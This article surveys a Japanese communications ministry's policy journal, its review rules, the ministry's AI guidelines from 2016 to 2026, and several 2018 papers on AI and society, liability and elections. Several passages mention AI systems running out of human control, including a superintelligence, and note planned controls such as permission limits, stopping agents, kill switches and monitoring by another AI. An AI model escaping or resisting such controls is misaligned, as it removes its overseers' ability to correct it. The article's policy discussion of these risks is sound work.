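# Jōhō Tsūshin Seisaku Kenkyū: the policy journal of Japan's communications ministry and its papers on AI

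## What the journal is, when it began and how it chooses papers

Jōhō Tsūshin Seisaku Kenkyū (情報通信政策研究, officially *Journal of Information and Communications Policy* in English) is a free academic journal, mostly in Japanese, about policy on telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet. A research institute of Japan's communications ministry has published it since November 2017. The second volume included a special issue on artificial intelligence.

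The ministry is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, in Japanese Sōmushō, 総務省). Its priorities for 2026 range from local government finance and shrinking rural districts to 5G, submarine cables and the radio spectrum, and the journal deals with the communications half. The journal comes from the ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy (IICP, 情報通信政策研究所), which dates from April 2003. In the foreword (*巻頭言*) to the first issue, Tajiri, then the institute's director, described it as a specialist body for basic research that feeds into medium- and long-term policy planning. The institute also runs study groups to the same end. Its law study group, for example, is meant to help form future communications policy, according to the group's charter, *情報通信法学研究会 開催要綱*.

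### The start date and the two English titles

The institute's leaflet, *学術雑誌のご紹介* ("introducing our academic journal", 2019), and the page headers of the first issue date that issue to November 2017. The library database ERDB-JP, in its entry for *情報通信政策研究*, also lists 2017 as the year of the first online issue.

Other dates are sometimes given for the journal's start. The institute's publication rules are dated 15 March 2017, eight months before the journal published anything. The National Diet Library's record of *情報通信政策研究* gives 2018 as the start date and lists the journal as an annual, but that record is for the paper edition, and the library's holdings begin with numbers 1 and 2 of volume 1 together. Some readers count from July 2010, when the institute launched a different publication, the Jōhō Tsūshin Seisaku Rebyū.

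The confusion over English titles comes from that older publication. J-STAGE, the article platform of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, lists it as *Information and Communications Policy Review*, the journal's predecessor, with its own serial number (ISSN 2435-6921; the journal's is 2432-9177). Citing a 2018 article under the "Review" title attributes it to the wrong periodical.

The Review ran to 12 issues, two in each fiscal year from 2010 to 2015. Tajiri counted 48 papers in it, of which 31 were peer-reviewed submissions and similar pieces and 17 were invited. J-STAGE has 49 registered items, one more than the count in the foreword, for unclear reasons. Its authors were mainly young and mid-career researchers. Japan's fiscal 2015 ended in March 2016, so the institute then published neither periodical for at least a year and a half.

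Tajiri wrote that the institute wanted the new journal to build on the Review and be a meeting place for researchers and practitioners from industry, universities and government. The institute would now publish invited papers continuously, and it would accept submissions all year round to make submitting easier for authors.

### How a paper gets in

The institute's publication rules, *情報通信政策研究所学術雑誌刊行規程* (2017), require papers to be about policy on the electromagnetic circulation of information or on the use of radio waves. Work that is mainly science or engineering is out of scope. The journal could therefore take a paper on who is liable when a neural network causes an accident, but not one on a new method of training the network.

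The leaflet divides the contents into invited papers by experts, peer-reviewed submissions by researchers, and explanations of new communications laws by the officials who drafted them. The rules further divide the peer-reviewed work into full papers and "research notes". A research note offers data, a finding or a question that could lead to further research but does not meet the standard of a full paper.

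The institute's submission guide, *学術雑誌『情報通信政策研究』投稿要領*, allows submissions from anyone with experience as a dedicated researcher or teacher at a university, or as a dedicated researcher at a public or non-profit research body. Time as a student does not count. Anyone else, such as a doctoral student, needs a recommendation from someone who qualifies. If a paper has several authors, only the first-named one can submit it. Papers can be up to 30,000 Japanese characters or 10,000 English words long. Authors give their names and affiliations on the first page, and the institute deletes these for the review. They must keep anything else that could identify them out of the manuscript, including the file's properties and phrases like "as we showed earlier".

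The manuscript then goes to the editorial board. The steps and deadlines come from the institute's review rules, *情報通信政策研究所学術雑誌査読規程* (2017), which the institute last amended in 2022:

1. Within three days the board picks one of its members as the responsible editor for that manuscript.
2. The responsible editor has five days to propose at least two reviewers who know the field, and the board has three days to choose at least two, from that list or from outside it.
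3. The reviewers have 30 days. They score the manuscript from 1 to 5 on field, usefulness, novelty, reliability, logic and presentation, and choose a verdict.
4. The responsible editor weighs the reports and drafts a decision within seven days.
5. The board settles the decision within three days. The author does not learn who the reviewers or the responsible editor were.

A manuscript can receive one of seven verdicts. It can be judged fit to publish as a full paper, fit after specified minor changes, or in need of rewriting and a second review. The same three verdicts exist for research notes, and the seventh is rejection. A submission that falls short as a full paper can still be published as a note.

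Those deadlines add up to 51 days, and a round of minor changes adds another 23. In practice, the early reviews took about 70 days on average, which is quick for a social science journal. Koichiro Agata, the Waseda University professor who chaired the board, gave that figure in his afterword (*編集後記*) to the fourth issue.

It is harder to judge how strict the reviewing is. The submission guide requires a full paper to meet the standard of a learned society's journal in the same field. But the review rules also require reviewers to aim to publish as many pieces as possible, because one purpose of the journal is to train researchers. Agata gave no acceptance rate that would show which instruction has more effect in practice.

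Invited papers do not go through this process. The institute asks an outside expert to write, and the director approves the result. The director, the research department's staff and the institute's special research fellows can also publish under the same heading with the director's approval. The heading printed on an article therefore shows whether it went through the process above.

| Heading on the article | What it is | Who decides | Peer review |
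|---|---|---|---|
| 特別寄稿, 寄稿論文 | Invited or in-house contribution | Director of the institute | None required |
| 論文（査読付） | Full paper | Editorial board | At least two reviewers |
| 調査研究ノート（査読付） | Research note | Editorial board | At least two reviewers |
| 解説 | Explanation, for example of a new law | The institute | None required |

### How much checking, and how much independence

Agata counted 4 peer-reviewed items, 14 invited ones and 1 explanation by officials in the new journal by its fourth issue. Most of these items were not refereed. About a fifth were peer-reviewed submissions, compared with about two thirds of the papers in the Review. Some of that drop must come from the decision to run invited papers continuously, and 19 items is a small number to draw a trend from.

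No later tally of this kind has turned up, but the J-STAGE listing of *Volume 8, Issue 1* (2024) gives some idea of the recent mix. Three of its nine articles explain newly passed acts on the telephone company NTT, large platforms' handling of takedown requests, and internet distribution by the public broadcaster NHK. These articles are good sources on what the drafters meant but poor ones for judging the laws. The listing does not show which of the other six were invited and which were reviewed.

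The journal is more independent than its predecessor. Under the institute's 2010 rules for the Review, *情報通信政策レビュー刊行規程*, the institute's director chaired a board of up to five editors. The journal's board can have up to 15 members (it started with nine, all academics), who elect their own chair. They decide on submissions by majority vote, and the director has no vote as director. But the director appoints the members, for renewable terms of up to two years, and the institute's research department provides the secretariat.

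The conflict-of-interest rule is narrow. It bars the author, any co-author and the person who recommended the submission from acting as responsible editor or reviewer, or from joining the board's discussion of the manuscript. It does not cover the author's colleagues or people who sit on a ministry panel with the author. These omissions could easily matter because Japanese communications policy is a small field.

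The ministry also influences what people write about. In its call for papers for a special issue on virtual spaces, *学術雑誌『情報通信政策研究』 第６巻第１号の特集について*, it explained why it thought the topic deserved study and invited submissions for peer review. Authors normally transfer their copyright to the institute and agree not to assert their moral rights (such as the right to object to changes) against it, even if it adapts their work. They may still post free copies.

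None of this is evidence that officials alter anyone's conclusions, but the journal's reviewed and invited papers are vetted quite differently. At least two specialists have assessed each reviewed paper, and a board of scholars has accepted it. To judge an invited paper, a reader has the author's reputation and a ministry official's approval.

### Hamada's opening essay

The first issue's case for the field begins with an invited paper by Junichi Hamada (2017), *情報通信政策研究の新たな段階に向けて* ("toward a new stage of information and communications policy research"). Hamada, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo, begins by revising his 1994 definition of information policy, which was the design of problem-solving programmes for the social system in which people produce, circulate and consume information. Finding this too narrow, he replaces "problem-solving programmes" with "social visions"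 and adds human behaviour, alongside the social system, as something policy addresses. Under the new definition, information and communications policy is the part of information policy that deals with computers and networks.

Hamada bases this on an underlying value, the "right to information". He means a person's right to shape their own information environment, which he considers necessary for any personal development. This is wider than the public's right to know what government is doing. He concedes that nobody could sue to enforce it. He uses it to connect and guide more specific interests, such as universal service, the traditional idea that everyone should have access to basic telecommunications.

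Based on this definition, he argues that lawyers and economists dominate existing research because policy studies tend to be about particular instruments, and that the field should include more work on culture and how people communicate. His example is the wave of regional schemes from the 1980s, with names like "Teletopia". They covered medicine, education, disaster prevention and much else, but focused mainly on convenience and local industry and never quite set out what a community should be. He sees a more promising approach in the work of the ministry's own expert panels on AI, with their "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会), a vision of society that allows for AI changing how people think and act.

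The last part, on regulation, is the most relevant to AI. Hamada argues that legislation lags behind technology, partly because a technology's social effects are hard to see early on and legal penalties are too severe to impose on a guess. He therefore thinks countries should share information and coordinate. In a footnote he names the draft AI development guidelines of the Conference toward AI Network Society, the later of those panels, as important in this respect. He also thinks governments should combine statute with softer methods: self-regulation, co-regulation (roughly, industry rules backed by the state) and "code", meaning rules built into the technology itself. He expects this to save the state money and to make citizens more mature, since people who have to work out rules with each other get practice in self-government.

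That last claim is attractive but has little support. Hamada gives no example of a self-regulatory scheme that had this effect, and he says such efforts are still experimental. The essay is best read as the outlook of a senior scholar whom the institute invited to write, and who viewed the ministry's AI work favorably before the journal had published any papers on it.

### Access and language

The whole journal is free to read on the institute's website and on J-STAGE. The institute posts each article when it is ready and groups the articles into two issues per volume, with roughly one volume per fiscal year. It sometimes gives away bound copies when its budget allows. Articles appear later on J-STAGE, where three dated 9 August 2024 were added only on 26 December. The Review's back issues went up in September 2020, according to their J-STAGE page.

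The latest issue on J-STAGE is volume 8, number 2, which the journal's current-issue page (2025) dates to January and March 2025. It has two articles, one by Zhang Kaihui on facial recognition and personal autonomy, the other by Shota Miura on smartphone use and well-being among 549 high school students. Given the usual delay, the lack of later issues on J-STAGE is weak evidence that the journal has stopped publishing. Readers can check the institute's own site for newer articles.

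Readers who don't know Japanese will find the older volumes difficult to read. In the J-STAGE listing of *Vol.2 No.1* (2018), the issue with the AI theme, all nine entries have the placeholder "[title in Japanese]" instead of an English title, and none has an English abstract. In its submission guide, the institute asks for an English abstract only when the paper is in English, which partly explains the gap. English coverage has improved lately, and eight of the nine articles in volume 8, number 1 have English abstracts, some of them detailed enough for readers to follow the argument.

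## The ministry's AI guidelines and the journal's part in them

The ministry's expert work on AI networking began in February 2016, 21 months before the journal's first issue. Its panels wrote guidelines for AI developers, then for AI users, and later, with the economy ministry, for businesses in general. The institute that publishes the journal also ran the early panels. The earliest guideline texts came out before the journal's first issue, so they cannot have drawn on its papers. The evidence that the papers influenced the later texts is mostly that the same people were involved in both the guidelines and the journal.

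### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

The institute set up a study group in February 2016 under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The group's central idea was "AI networking" (AIネットワーク化), which it defined in the institute's interim report of 15 April 2016 as building and upgrading communications network systems that include AI. Its successor, the Conference toward AI Network Society, described the idea more plainly in its *Report 2018* as AI systems connecting to the internet or another network, and then forming networks with each other or with other kinds of system.

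The experts chose to study networks because connected systems have larger effects, which can spread instantly over any distance. The choice also made AI a suitable subject for a communications ministry.

The group divided AI networking into four stages, adapted from a 2015 report by an earlier expert panel. The institute's summary of the interim report lists the risks the group expected at each stage.

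| Stage | What happens | Example | Risks expected to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each AI supports people on its own, usually over the internet | Searching case law or medical cases | Security, accidents, crime, privacy, harm to consumers, opacity |
| 2 | AIs form networks and coordinate automatically | Cars and roadside sensors relay road conditions to the vehicles behind | Network failures, and more of most stage 1 risks |
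| 3 | AI networks extend people's physical and mental abilities | Decoding brain activity | Threats to dignity and autonomy |
| 4 | People and AI networks coexist | AI that resembles a capable butler or a friend | Loss of control, damage to democracy and government |

The Conference later loosened the order of the stages, acknowledging in a footnote to *Report 2018* that the third need not come after the second and that the fourth could arrive without the third. The group's matching of risks to stages now looks more doubtful, because it expected loss of control only in the last stage and the ministry is already working on measures to stop AI agents that malfunction.

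The Wisdom Network Society (智連社会) is the society the group wanted to see by stage four. The idea builds on a series of definitions. Data are fragments of fact, information is data with meaning, and knowledge is a systematic store of both. Intelligence is the function of analysing all of these to create more, and wisdom is the human ability to use intelligence to deal with things. The group hoped that people would use AI networks to connect their wisdom and cooperate across every field. By 2018 the Conference had defined wisdom more ambitiously, as the ability to imagine how people and society should be and to solve the problems in the way.

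In its second report, *報告書 2016 ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), the study group explained that it had chosen its grammar deliberately. Stage four is a state of affairs in which "people and" AI networks coexist (*ningen to*). In the Wisdom Network Society it is people who do the coexisting (*ningen ga*), because they remain in charge of the technology. The group also set out eight basic ideas for such a society:

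- everyone shares in the benefits
- human dignity and individual autonomy
- innovative research and fair competition
- controllability and transparency
- democratic participation by stakeholders
- harmony between physical space and cyberspace
- lively local communities
- international cooperation on global problems

Part of this is true by definition, because if only humans can have wisdom, a society built on wisdom will be human-centred however capable machines become. In a footnote to the 2016 report, the group raised the more specific worry that if AI networks connect people seamlessly, their ideas of happiness might converge, making it harder to defend a social order in which each person pursues their own idea of happiness.

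### From the G7 proposal to the 2019 guidelines

The group's work reached other governments within weeks. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister, handed out eight draft principles for AI research and development. She proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion of them with help from bodies such as the OECD, and the other countries agreed. The summary of the interim report gives the principles as follows:

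- **Transparency:** people can explain and verify what the system does.
- **User support:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable choices.
- **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
- **Security:** the system is robust and reliable.
- **Safety:** the system does not endanger the life or body of users or third parties.
- **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
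- **Ethics:** developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- **Accountability:** developers answer to users.

The group's list of risks explains why transparency and controllability mattered to it. It feared that algorithms could become too opaque for people to control a system properly, so transparency is partly a means to control. It counted both an ordinary system running out of control and the arrival of a superintelligence as loss of control, so one principle had to cover two very different problems.

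In October 2016 the ministry reorganised the study group into the Conference, which first met on 31 October with Sudoh as chair. An issues paper from the institute's research department, the Conference's secretariat, followed on 13 December. It proposed that "developer" include anyone who combines several AIs into one working system or offers a network service using AI they developed themselves. It also gave a separate heading to a possible principle of "collaboration" between systems. The public could comment until 31 January 2017, according to the timetable in the ministry's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017).

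The Conference published its draft R&D guidelines on 28 July 2017, as part of *Report 2017*. They have nine principles, the original eight plus collaboration. Their full title calls them a draft for international discussion, and they were not binding. Sudoh writes in the journal's AI issue that delegates from many countries praised them highly at OECD and UNESCO conferences, but Sudoh had chaired the panel that wrote them.

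The Conference then turned from people who build AI to people who use it or supply its data. It met eight times between October 2017 and May 2018, counting subcommittee meetings. It also interviewed 17 companies, public agencies and industry bodies about self-driving, medicine, hiring, finance and automation. The Conference withheld their names and the content of the interviews to protect business plans, so readers can't check what the interviews contributed.

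*Report 2018*, dated 17 July 2018, set out ten draft utilization principles: proper use, proper learning, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Fairness and proper learning were new. Controllability no longer had its own heading, perhaps because users have less control than developers over how a system works.

In the same report, the Conference explained that it was writing guidelines rather than proposing a law because AI was still at an early stage and binding rules could discourage people from developing or using it. It preferred to build consensus through shared good practice and non-binding guidance.

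The finished utilization guidelines came out on 9 August 2019 as an annex to the next annual report. According to the report's Japanese overview, the annex explains each principle, describes how organisations generally go about using AI, and sets out when to consider each one. The ministry's tentative translation, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019), calls them the "AI Utilization Guidelines". We Count, a project on inclusive AI, explains in its catalogue entry *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines* that they are mainly for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business, and that they encourage voluntary action.

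### The AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Act

By 2022 Japanese businesses had three sets of government guidance on AI, two from the ministry and a guide to AI governance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The two ministries merged and updated them as the AI Guidelines for Business, which they published on 19 April 2024 after a month of public comment. In their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they also credit the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on advanced AI that began under Japan's presidency in 2023.

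Version 1.1 followed on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to the dates in the marked-up text of *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026). The main text covers the aims and what businesses should do, with separate parts for developers, providers and users. A long annex explains how to do it, with checklists and worked examples, according to the ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026).

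The latest update was largely a response to AI agents and to "physical AI" such as robots. According to the ministries' presentation on the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), panel members and businesses wanted the guidelines to name specific risks and give examples of countermeasures. They also questioned whether the division into developers, providers and users still matched reality, and worried that the growing text would be too much for small firms and local governments.

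The next version is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The news site reported that on 30 October 2026 the ministry presented a plan to reorganise the measures for agents and robots by role. The measures include giving a system only the permissions it needs and stopping it when something goes wrong. If that report is right, controllability, one of the eight principles of 2016, is becoming a set of practical instructions.

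The guidelines now exist alongside the AI Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September. The Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 really addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). The law firm warns clients that they still can't ignore the subject, because guidance fills in what the Act leaves out. That guidance consists of the AI Guidelines for Business and a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the latter under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025.

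Binding duties may come next. A Cabinet Office working group presented a draft outline for revising the system on 18 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Providers of powerful AI, including foreign ones, would have to take safety measures and report to the government if criminals could use their AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, nuclear or similar weapons. Penalties would apply only to those who failed to comply with reporting requirements or orders. This would be a clear departure from the Conference's view in 2018 that law could discourage development. However, the plan is still only an outline, and this report's only source for it is a little-known outlet.

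### Do the journal's papers underpin these texts?

The journal can't have influenced the draft R&D guidelines, because the Conference published them about four months before the journal had published anything. The journal's AI issue of December 2018 also came too late to influence the draft utilization principles. Sudoh's paper in that issue cites a Cabinet Office draft published on 27 December, so he can't have finished it until more than five months after *Report 2018*.

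The utilization guidelines of August 2019 are the first text that the journal's AI issue could have influenced. Little was left to decide by then. *Report 2018* had already listed the points to settle under each of the ten principles and made them the Conference's next task. A journal paper could still have affected how the Conference settled one of these points, but that would be a much smaller role than providing the basis for the guidelines.

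The clearest citations are in the journal, where articles cite the ministry's AI documents. Sudoh quotes two passages on the Wisdom Network Society from *Report 2018* and builds on them, but describes his paper's reflections as his own. Hamada's opening essay cites the draft R&D guidelines.

The first 16 pages of *Report 2018* cover AI networking, the Wisdom Network Society and the start of the survey of Japanese policy. They contain more than 50 footnotes but no reference to the journal. To support a point about the role of communities in the Wisdom Network Society, the Conference cites the handout from a talk Hamada gave at the ministry's symposium in March 2017. It does not cite his journal essay, which also discusses that society and had been out for eight months when the report appeared.

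Similarly, the earlier interim report's note on the difference between knowledge and wisdom cites five books or book chapters. Hamada wrote one, and he and Sudoh were among the editors of another.

This is a small sample. The chapter on the draft principles starts on page 47 of *Report 2018*, and there were few journal papers to cite in July 2018. The later annual reports and the full text of the AI Guidelines for Business would be a better test, but whether they cite the journal is still an open question. The two ministries have published an account of their sources. For version 1.0 they name the three earlier guidelines, a 2023 paper by the government's AI Strategy Council, the Hiroshima process, their own expert panels and public comments. For version 1.2 they name the views of panel members, a business survey and research on trends in AI governance. The journal is on neither list. Its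 papers might have been part of the trend research, but there is no evidence of that in the account.

The overlap in people is much easier to show. Sudoh was still chairing the Conference in March 2026, with Susumu Hirano as vice-chair, according to the secretariat's report for that month. Both have written for the journal. Hamada praised the Conference's work, but *Report 2018* lists him as one of its advisers. The institute's research department was the secretariat for the Conference's early drafting and is also the secretariat for the journal's editorial board.

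Officials who worked on the guidelines also dealt with the journal, and some of its authors sat on the panel. Ideas from their papers may have come up in meetings, or officials may have read drafts. But panel members could influence the guidelines by speaking at meetings, without needing the journal. The simpler explanation for Sudoh's paper is that the institute gave him, as the panel's chair, somewhere to develop the ideas behind work the panel had already published.

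Scholars have also had a more direct way to reach officials. Some time after the 2019 report, the institute created an AI subgroup of its law study group, with Hirano as head. In its notice, *情報通信法学研究会「AI分科会」の創設について*, the institute linked the subgroup to a task from that report, examining what legal system AI would need. Members present research on AI law in Japan and abroad. The institute does not ask them to reach conclusions and treats what they say as personal opinion. The subgroup's discussions could therefore inform a guideline without being cited in it.

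By March 2026, the International Strategy Bureau was running the ministry's side of the work on the AI Guidelines for Business, so the institute that publishes the journal no longer provides the secretariat for the guidelines.

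## The AI papers of 2018 to 2022

The journal's main collection on AI is volume 2, number 1, which came out on 28 December 2018. The institute's leaflet gives its theme as AIネットワーク化と経済・社会・法システムの変容 ("AI networking and the transformation of economic, social and legal systems"). Five of its nine articles are:

- Osamu Sudoh (2018), *人工知能がもたらす社会的インパクトと人間の共進化*, on AI's social impact and how people might develop alongside it
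- Shoko Suzuki (2018), *AI時代の技術文明と人間社会*, on technological civilisation and what "human" means
- Susumu Hirano (2018), *AIネットワークと製造物責任*, on liability for defective products that contain AI
- Harumichi Yuasa (2018), *理念・原理・制度とサイバーセキュリティ法制*, on protecting elections from online interference
- Atsushi Umino (2018), *監視型情報収集と憲法35条1項との関係*, on state surveillance and the constitution

The English contents page of the Journal of Information and Communications Policy (2018) lists the other four papers without titles. They are by Koichi Hori, Kenji Takechi, Tadashi Omori and a team of three.

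Some of the nine papers probably fall outside the AI theme. The institute numbered the pages by part, and the invited papers are in part I. Part II begins with Omori's paper and includes Umino's, which was peer-reviewed, so it appears to be for ordinary submissions. That would leave six papers on the theme, all apparently invited and therefore not peer-reviewed.

### What would be left for people to do

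Besides the Conference, Sudoh was chairing a Cabinet Office council on principles for a "human-centred" AI society. He leaves out the details of both panels' deliberations and gives his own thoughts on networks, AI and creativity. The core of these ideas comes from his 1995 book *複合的ネットワーク社会* ("complex network society").

He begins by explaining how technologies become dominant. Following the American scholars Michael Piore and Charles Sabel, he describes periods when many technologies compete, and then long periods when firms copy the winner because they have invested heavily in it and alternatives are risky. He rejects the label of technological determinist because markets, politics and culture also affect which technology wins. He argues that AI took off in the 2010s because global networks, plentiful data and cloud computing already existed.

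Sudoh then divides what people do into three kinds of action. Purposive action (合目的的行為) is the efficient use of given means to reach a given end. He also calls it optimising, and notes that people have long judged each other's ability by it because it is easy to measure. He thinks AI can take over some of this work because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is extremely good at optimising. Once somebody has fixed the goal and the means, only the search for the best route remains. His examples are chatbots that sell goods or staff a counter, self-driving trucks, and automated X-rays and blood tests.

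Conforming action (同調的行為) means following the norms of a group, whose members may exclude anyone who breaks them. Sudoh puts teaching, care and social work in this category because they need compassion and passion, qualities that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had contrasted with AI's optimising in a talk that August. AI could do the functional parts of these jobs while people supply the rest. The category is somewhat muddled, because conforming for fear of exclusion is not compassion, and a good social worker sometimes has to defy the group.

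Creative action (創造的行為) means connecting information from different areas of life, and changing how one connects it. A creative person questions the goals that people take as given in purposive action and the norms they obey in conforming action. Sudoh thinks few people have had the chance to do this, because most have a limited range of social circles. He hopes AI and networks will give many more people that chance.

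Sudoh warns that networks tend to become closed, as information and authority collect in a few hands and a free association turns into a hierarchy. His remedy is for people to belong to several networks. Suppose A and B both belong to network 1, and each also belongs to a different second network. Both can combine ideas from two places, which is how Sudoh thinks individuality and creativity develop. They also bring outside ideas into network 1 and keep it from going stale. Neither depends on it completely, so both keep their autonomy, presumably because they can turn to their other network.

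The mechanism is plausible, but Sudoh supports it only with a diagram from his book and gives no data. It also depends on who runs the networks. Someone with five circles of friends on one social media platform has plenty of overlap, but a single company still decides what they see.

Sudoh also held in 2018 that deep learning was poor at creativity and strategy, because both require handling relations in many dimensions at once. The claim about strategy was doubtful even then, since AI had already beaten people at chess and Go, as Suzuki mentions in the same issue. Sudoh could have replied that the rules of Go fix the goal, which makes winning a kind of optimising. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is much harder to reconcile with a general weakness in creativity. A narrower version of his view might survive, because proving a theorem that somebody else has stated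 doesn't show whether AI can question the goals it is given.

He ends with a personal proposal for a university curriculum in three levels:

1. Students learn that different fields see the world differently, and how to move between them. They study theories of knowledge and existence, logical reasoning, and how to reflect on their own thinking. The suggested reading includes the philosophers Ernst Cassirer and Martin Heidegger.
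2. They learn to frame problems with mathematical models, then statistics, then a range of AI algorithms and how to combine them. Sudoh thinks this level decides whether people can control AI as a tool.
3. They carry out real projects on powerful computers and learn by trial and error.

Sudoh starts from the principle on education and literacy in the Cabinet Office council's draft, which says that AI developers should know some social science and ethics as well as the technology. He goes further by putting philosophy first. He thinks people who learn in tension with AI will develop together with it, which is the "co-evolution" of his title. He doesn't say who would teach this or how long it would take. The plan also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because it is for advanced education, while elsewhere he wants creativity to spread to the many.

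### Who the "human" in human-centred AI is

By 2018 "human-centred" was a standard phrase in official documents on AI, from a G7 ministers' declaration in Turin to the Conference's reports. Suzuki, a Kyoto University professor who also leads an AI ethics team at the research institute RIKEN, supports the aim but sees two dangers in the phrase. Officials may treat one picture of human beings as self-evident, and people may use the phrase to put human interests above those of every other living thing.

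She argues that people have to learn the skills a machine requires and gradually forget the skills it makes unnecessary. Humans therefore change along with their technology, so there is no fixed human standpoint from which to measure the change.

Suzuki illustrates this with two "communication revolutions". The first ran from the late 17th to the late 18th century, when people left villages where everybody knew their grandparents and moved to cities full of strangers. They had to learn how to present themselves and read others. Books on manners and guides to judging character from faces sold in huge numbers, and people took to diaries and detective stories. This produced the modern citizen, who watches and governs himself. The second revolution began in the late 20th century and continues today. People now live partly online and keep up many weak ties, and information systems tag them much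 as they tag objects. Robots respond to human feelings as if they had feelings themselves, and she thinks nobody yet knows the risks of getting used to that.

She concludes that scholars should re-examine the concepts that modern institutions assume: the individual, self-determination, responsibility, autonomy, consent and accountability. She wants them to examine each concept separately and then how they all fit together. One of her examples is the idea that people own their personal data, which is hard to maintain when they must hand it over to get a service.

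This is the deepest challenge to the ministry's guidelines in any of these papers, though Suzuki doesn't present it as one. She cites human dignity and individual autonomy as basic ideas of the Wisdom Network Society without objecting to them. But if autonomy needs rethinking, telling developers to respect it doesn't specify what they should respect.

The history alone doesn't show that autonomy is out of date, as Suzuki claims, because an idea can come from 18th-century city life and still be right. She would need cases in which the concept gives the wrong answer, and the data example may instead show companies violating a sound concept. Suzuki accepts that much of the modern system should stay, and she offers no new definition of autonomy to compare with the old one.

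However these questions are settled, she wants outsiders to examine AI research from the design stage onward, and suggests requiring such projects to collaborate with scholars in the humanities and social sciences. She also recommends a public portal like that of Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme, where about 200 researchers in seven groups work on the technology and its social effects. She complains that anyone looking for the same information in Japan has to go from agency to agency.

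Suzuki also claims that the human quality and virtue of developers determine the quality of AI. She makes a better case for outside review, pointing out that even a researcher with good intentions can't foresee every effect of the work alone.

### Who pays when a product with AI in it fails

Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, keeps much closer to the text of the guidelines. He goes through eight of the nine principles in the draft R&D guidelines, leaving out privacy, and discusses what each brings to mind for a product liability lawyer. He had sat on the ministry's AI panels since 2016 and praises the Conference as a gathering of Japan's best minds, so he was unlikely to attack its work, though he says the opinions in the paper are his own.

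Japan's Product Liability Act applies only to movable physical goods, so it covers a car containing AI but not AI on its own. An injured person has to show that the car had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety it should ordinarily have, and that the defect caused the injury. They do not have to prove negligence.

From this Hirano builds his most interesting argument:

1. A self-driving car malfunctions and hurts someone. A court finds it defective, and the carmaker pays.
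2. The real cause was AI from another company, so the carmaker asks that company to reimburse it.
3. The carmaker has to show that the AI caused the crash. The AI is too opaque for anyone to establish this, and the claim fails.
4. The AI supplier therefore pays nothing. Its prices don't reflect the cost of accidents, so it sells too much of a dangerous product and has little reason to make it safer.
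5. The carmaker has paid for another company's mistake, and may give up a useful line of business.

Hirano compares this to deliberately firing on the wrong target. The problem is worse when cars exchange data with roadside equipment, because investigators then have to choose among the car's AI, the rest of the car, the equipment's AI and the rest of the equipment.

Step 4 matters most because liability law is supposed to prevent accidents as well as compensate victims. But the step assumes that only a lawsuit after a crash can put pressure on the AI supplier. Before choosing a supplier, a carmaker can demand test results, a lower price or a contribution to any damages, and it will bargain harder the more often it expects to pay for crashes. Opacity after an accident doesn't prevent this. Step 4 is more convincing where the carmaker has little bargaining power, and most convincing for roadside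 equipment, whose operator may have no contract with the carmaker.

Hirano's own section on transparency raises a problem for step 3 too. He discusses a 2013 ruling by a federal court in California about a Toyota Camry that sped up and hit a building. The driver blamed the car, and Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. Experts could not determine which was right. Under the American malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff can sometimes prove a defect from circumstantial evidence, normally by ruling out other causes. The plaintiff had not ruled out a pedal mistake, but the judge still let the case go to a jury, partly because Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures. A record showing no failures would have helped Toyota.

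Hirano takes this as a warning that makers of products with AI may have to explain that the AI was not at fault. It also means that opacity is partly the manufacturer's choice. A carmaker that logs the AI's inputs and its commands to the car can often tell whether the fault was in the AI or the brakes, even if nobody can explain why the AI gave a command. Making the carmaker pay first gives it a reason to keep such a log.

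Hatsuru Morita's *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方* (2017) starts from the view that AI accidents often have causes on both the developer's and the user's side, and that perfect AI is impossible. Hirano cites Morita to support his point that it is difficult to recover money from the supplier. But if Morita is right about causes, making the supplier bear the whole cost would give users less reason to be careful. Hirano seems aware of this, because under the safety principle he discusses risks that both sides can reduce, and he stresses that product liability is not absolute.

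So the argument supports good record-keeping better than it supports the claim that deterrence will break down. The Conference's draft utilization principles of July 2018, which Hirano quotes, had already suggested that AI service providers and business users keep records of inputs and outputs where lives are at stake, as in self-driving. Hirano adds a reason for companies to take this voluntary principle seriously, which is that a court may hold missing records against them. He expects that legal scrutiny will eventually extend to measures that prevent accidents, such as monitoring by another AI or a kill switch, where these are feasible.

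### Elections as something to protect in themselves

Unlike the injuries and car damage that Hirano discusses, the harm that Yuasa, of the Institute of Information Security, examines has no obvious victim. Japanese law protects personal data, trade secrets and state secrets from cyberattack, and Yuasa asks what protects the institutions of democracy, using elections as his case.

Yuasa first broadens the idea of an attack on an election, drawing on the American think tank New America to separate three stages. Attackers can try to shape what voters think, for example with false stories or messages aimed at individuals. They can alter voter rolls or vote records. They can also cause confusion by taking down the websites that direct people to polling stations and announce results. Security specialists used to concentrate on voting equipment, and he thinks the 2016 American presidential election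 showed why this focus is too narrow.

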